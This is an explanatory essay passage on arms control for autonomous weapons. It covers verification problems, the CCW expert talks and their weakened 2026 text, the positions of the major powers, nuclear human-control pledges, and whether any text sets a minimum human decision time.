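Sceptics can point to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", as Altmann reports. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem to the one facing the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biological research is spread across many countries and companies, and most of it has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Political conditions for arms control are also poor, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

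Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that checks don't have to be perfect, because records, inspections and ordinary intelligence would together make cheating too risky for an uncertain military benefit. This argument depends on how large the benefit is. If a state gains *G* points by cheating successfully and loses *L* points if caught, cheating is worthwhile only while the chance of detection is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a loss of one point and a gain of 0.2, a 17 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the prospect of winning a war raises the gain to five points, the chance has to be at least 83 percent.

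Repeated checks can help in peacetime. If each check has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, 20 checks have an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one. But this works only against a state that cheats routinely, because a fast mode that stays switched off until war begins might pass every check.

States can also reduce the gain from cheating by keeping their forces apart. If armed drones stay 10 kilometres apart, as in the earlier example, a state that secretly removes a five-second delay saves five seconds on a six-minute flight. Between two swarms a few hundred metres apart, the same five seconds could decide the fight. Partial checks on a delay may therefore be enough when forces are far apart, but much stronger ones would be needed at close range, where a flash war is most likely.

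## What have governments agreed to, and what have they refused?

Governments have not yet agreed on a limit on reaction speed. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and several have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. But none of the main texts they have produced appears to set a minimum time for a person to decide.

### A treaty that any member can block

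Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members can add a protocol, which is a separate agreement on a particular kind of weapon. All 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Even if each member independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28 percent.

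Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, for example in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. But states with the most advanced weapons would lose their veto there and would probably stay out, as the arms control specialist Simon Cleobury explained in a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Their absence would matter more for a speed limit than for a ban based on ethics, because a speed limit is meant to change how rivals' weapons react to each other.

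### Which weapons the experts' text covers

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings and drafted "elements" that states could later turn into an agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Hours before the group adopted its final version, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript.

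On that reading, the South Korean gun turret described earlier would probably count as autonomous even when its owner uses the mode that requires a password, because it can also fire by itself. Whether a weapon counts also depends on who picks the target. The definition covers a weapon set to attack any tank it finds, but may not cover one that officers send to attack a particular enemy formation they have identified.

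The text does not seem to cover software that only recommends targets to people, such as Lavender, so it would not regulate a reviewer who approves each name in 20 seconds.

### What the experts removed

The text became weaker in stages. On 3 September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph about making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He explained, in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. The American delegate praised the overall balance but wanted to check that the text described the law accurately.

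The larger cuts came on the last day. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI (relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

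Other accounts support much of this. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also names the United States and Russia. It reports that the final text no longer refers to ethics, weapon design and development, or whether people can predict, rely on, explain and trace what a weapon does. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

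The loss of predictability matters most for a flash war. A state cannot test its swarm against a rival's real software, so a state that took the clause seriously might have had to keep its swarm away from the rival's. Human review of targets would have slowed some attacks, but the Post's account mentions no minimum review time.

The cuts may partly reflect a real legal problem. Turkey, for example, has not joined one of the main treaties on the law of war, and it stated for the record that the text's "must" clauses only restate duties that each state already has. The chair also acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain technical terms in the draft as agreed legal terms. But those objections could have led to clearer wording instead of deletion.

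Human Rights Watch also reports that the experts narrowed the text from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. This leaves out the UN Charter, which governs when states may use force. The Charter still applies to autonomous weapons, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms, but the narrower text does less to address the danger that a mistaken shot could start a war.

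Two drone swarms could start a war without breaking the usual rules about civilians. If they met far out at sea and attacked only each other, every target could be lawful. A weapon can therefore comply with humanitarian law and still react too fast for anyone to prevent a war.

### Why supporters want a treaty

In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Despite this support, the committee could not make the CCW's members open negotiations.

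Supporters mostly argue from law and ethics. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, says that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, raises concerns about unlawful killings, biased software and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn adds that limits must come before armies start using such weapons routinely.

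The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives more specific reasons. A weapon that targets people may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus might carry soldiers in the morning and its ordinary passengers in the afternoon, when a weapon with outdated instructions could still attack it. An earlier draft included this restriction, but the governmental experts dropped it before the September session.

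Austria wants one set of rules to keep countries from each interpreting the law in their own way. This is the supporters' best argument on crisis-stability grounds, because rivals need to know what each other's weapons may do. But only a rule about how weapons behave near a rival's forces would provide much of that knowledge, and the supporters' main demands do not include one.

### Why the United States and Russia object

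The United States set out its case against a treaty in a working paper of 4 November 2026, according to a Newsweek report relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. It argues that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It says states can adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them as technology changes, whereas a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also says nobody has shown that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

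Some of this is persuasive. A treaty that fixed a delay at five seconds might soon look wrong, because little research supports that number. Autonomy can also protect civilians, as when a missile defence system ignores everything except incoming missiles. But a government can easily drop a rule that it can easily update, and rivals who might not join a treaty might not follow a voluntary guideline either.

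Russia takes a similar position. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. He saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive limits and expected autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian benefits. If each state chooses its own form of control, one could require an officer to approve every attack while its rival treats writing the software's instructions as sufficient control. Both could claim to comply, and neither would know how much time the other's officers had to decide.

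India and Turkey also prefer something short of a treaty (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). India worries about stigmatising new technology and points out that countries face different threats. Turkey insists that human control does not mean constant, direct control over every stage of an attack. China's delegate was less specific and committed China to very little. He supported developing rules under the convention and a next step that everyone could accept.

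None of these governments defended its position at the meeting by saying it needed to react faster than a rival, though that may be part of the reason. Cleobury considers it one of the biggest barriers to any arms control that the major powers want to keep their options open.

### Two more years

The CCW's members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to hold up the agenda alone.

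Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Campaigners asked for a treaty within one year. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text.

Early on 21 November the conference gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument", a term that covers both treaties and non-binding texts, and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the outcome as a major step forward, according to an extract in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with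 minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Nakamitsu's view seems fair as a description of the process, because the experts now have to draft an instrument rather than just its elements. But members still disagree over whether it will bind anyone, and any of them can block the result in 2028. A state that wants to delay also loses little by agreeing to two more years of talks while it keeps developing its weapons.

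### Is there a time limit in any of these texts?

The December 2025 draft comes closest. Under it, states "should" control a weapon's effects by, for example, limiting how long and where it operates and how many attacks it makes on its own. These are versions of the limits described earlier, but the draft gives no figures.

The draft also calls for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner", or that can disable themselves. It does not define "timely". An order that takes effect within a minute might be soon enough for a drone that searches a field for 30 minutes, but it would be far too late for two swarms a few hundred metres apart.

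The final text keeps the requirement for human control and judgement, but Panama complained that it had lost some of the guidance on how to apply them. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a minimum decision time. The table compares the CCW texts with the main nuclear and national commitments.

| Text | Legal force | Main safeguard | Limit stated in time |
|---|---|---|---|
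| Experts' draft, December 2025 | None | Human judgement and control, testing and legal review | Limits on duration and "timely" deactivation, without figures |
| Experts' final text, September 2026 | None | Human control and judgement, existing law | None in the chair's or Human Rights Watch's summary |
| American, British and French nuclear statement, 2022 | None | Human control and involvement | None in the pledge |
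| US political declaration, February 2023 | None | A responsible chain of command and the ability to switch systems off | No minimum decision time |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | None | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None in the pledge |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding on US forces | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No minimum decision time |

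A state could satisfy the main safeguard in every row and still give its officers only a few seconds to decide. A predictability requirement would not necessarily slow a weapon, since a gun that always fires within half a second is predictable. Legal review could in theory lead a government to require a delay, but reviewers mainly ask whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether it gives two governments time to talk.

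### What the nuclear powers have promised

The nuclear pledges are the clearest agreement between rivals so far. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kimball quotes both statements.

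Because the two promises are worded differently, the same launch could break one but not the other. Suppose software mistakes a reflection for a missile and sends the warning straight to a president, who then orders a launch. This would probably break the 2022 promise, because no person helped check the information, but it could be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement, because a person still made the decision. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, might satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, since an officer in a bunker had to act before any missiles flew.

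Washington and Moscow repeated similar promises in 2026, in reports for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States said it would keep a person in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president's decisions and carrying them out. Russia said human judgement played a decisive role in its nuclear forces and called this approach an "immutable constant". If Singer is right that leaders don't want to give up the decision, these promises are easy to make and more likely to last, but they also have less effect on what governments do.

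None of the pledges sets a minimum time for the person to decide. Petrov had no such rule in 1983 either. "There was no rule about how long we were allowed to think," he told the BBC, in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. He knew that every second he waited took time away from his leaders. He needed 23 minutes to be sure that nothing had happened. That is longer than the 20 minutes the leader in the earlier example had, even with half an hour of warning.

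States would find it hard to promise a minimum time for decisions because an attacker largely determines how much warning they get. They could more easily promise to explain what human control means in their own forces. In December 2025 the General Assembly urged nuclear powers to publish policies on this. Kimball says these powers have not held sustained talks with one another about how to put human control into practice.

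### Declarations and summits

For conventional weapons, the United States once led the effort to write voluntary rules. In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, it announced a political declaration with 12 proposals. The declaration says states should keep a responsible human chain of command, design systems that can detect unintended consequences, and be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves. It doesn't say how quickly states should be able to deactivate a system, which is also the weakness of the experts' call for "timely" deactivation.

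The original declaration repeated the 2022 promise about human control of nuclear weapons almost word for word. Kimball notes that later versions omit it, and that diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration. The change supports the American argument that voluntary rules are easy to update, though this update removed a safeguard.

More than 50 states at the same summit, including the United States and China, also backed a separate "call to action". According to the Washington Examiner, they recognised that adopting AI too slowly could leave a military at a disadvantage, while adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. These are the two fears behind the assurance game described earlier. The call offered more research and shared lessons about risk, which might build some trust, but it gave states no way to know whether others were holding back. Russia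 was absent because the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kimball thinks they have done useful work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support. He also thinks they cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear risks.

In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, not how quickly a weapon reacts. Militaries could still benefit from disclosing incidents to each other, as in the incidents agreement Horowitz suggests.

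### An American rule under revision

The most detailed American rules are national. According to 凤凰网, the Biden administration's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 contains several clauses similar to those that the experts cut from the UN text. The United States therefore seems to have opposed internationally some of what it required of its own forces.

These positions may be consistent. A government might be willing to follow a rule it can interpret and change, but not to let other states hold it to the same words. It may also have expected its own rule to change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version.

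The revision could weaken the directive or clarify it, for example by defining what counts as human judgement. Neither change would create a mutual limit, because the directive applies only to American forces and the US government can rewrite it without consulting anyone.
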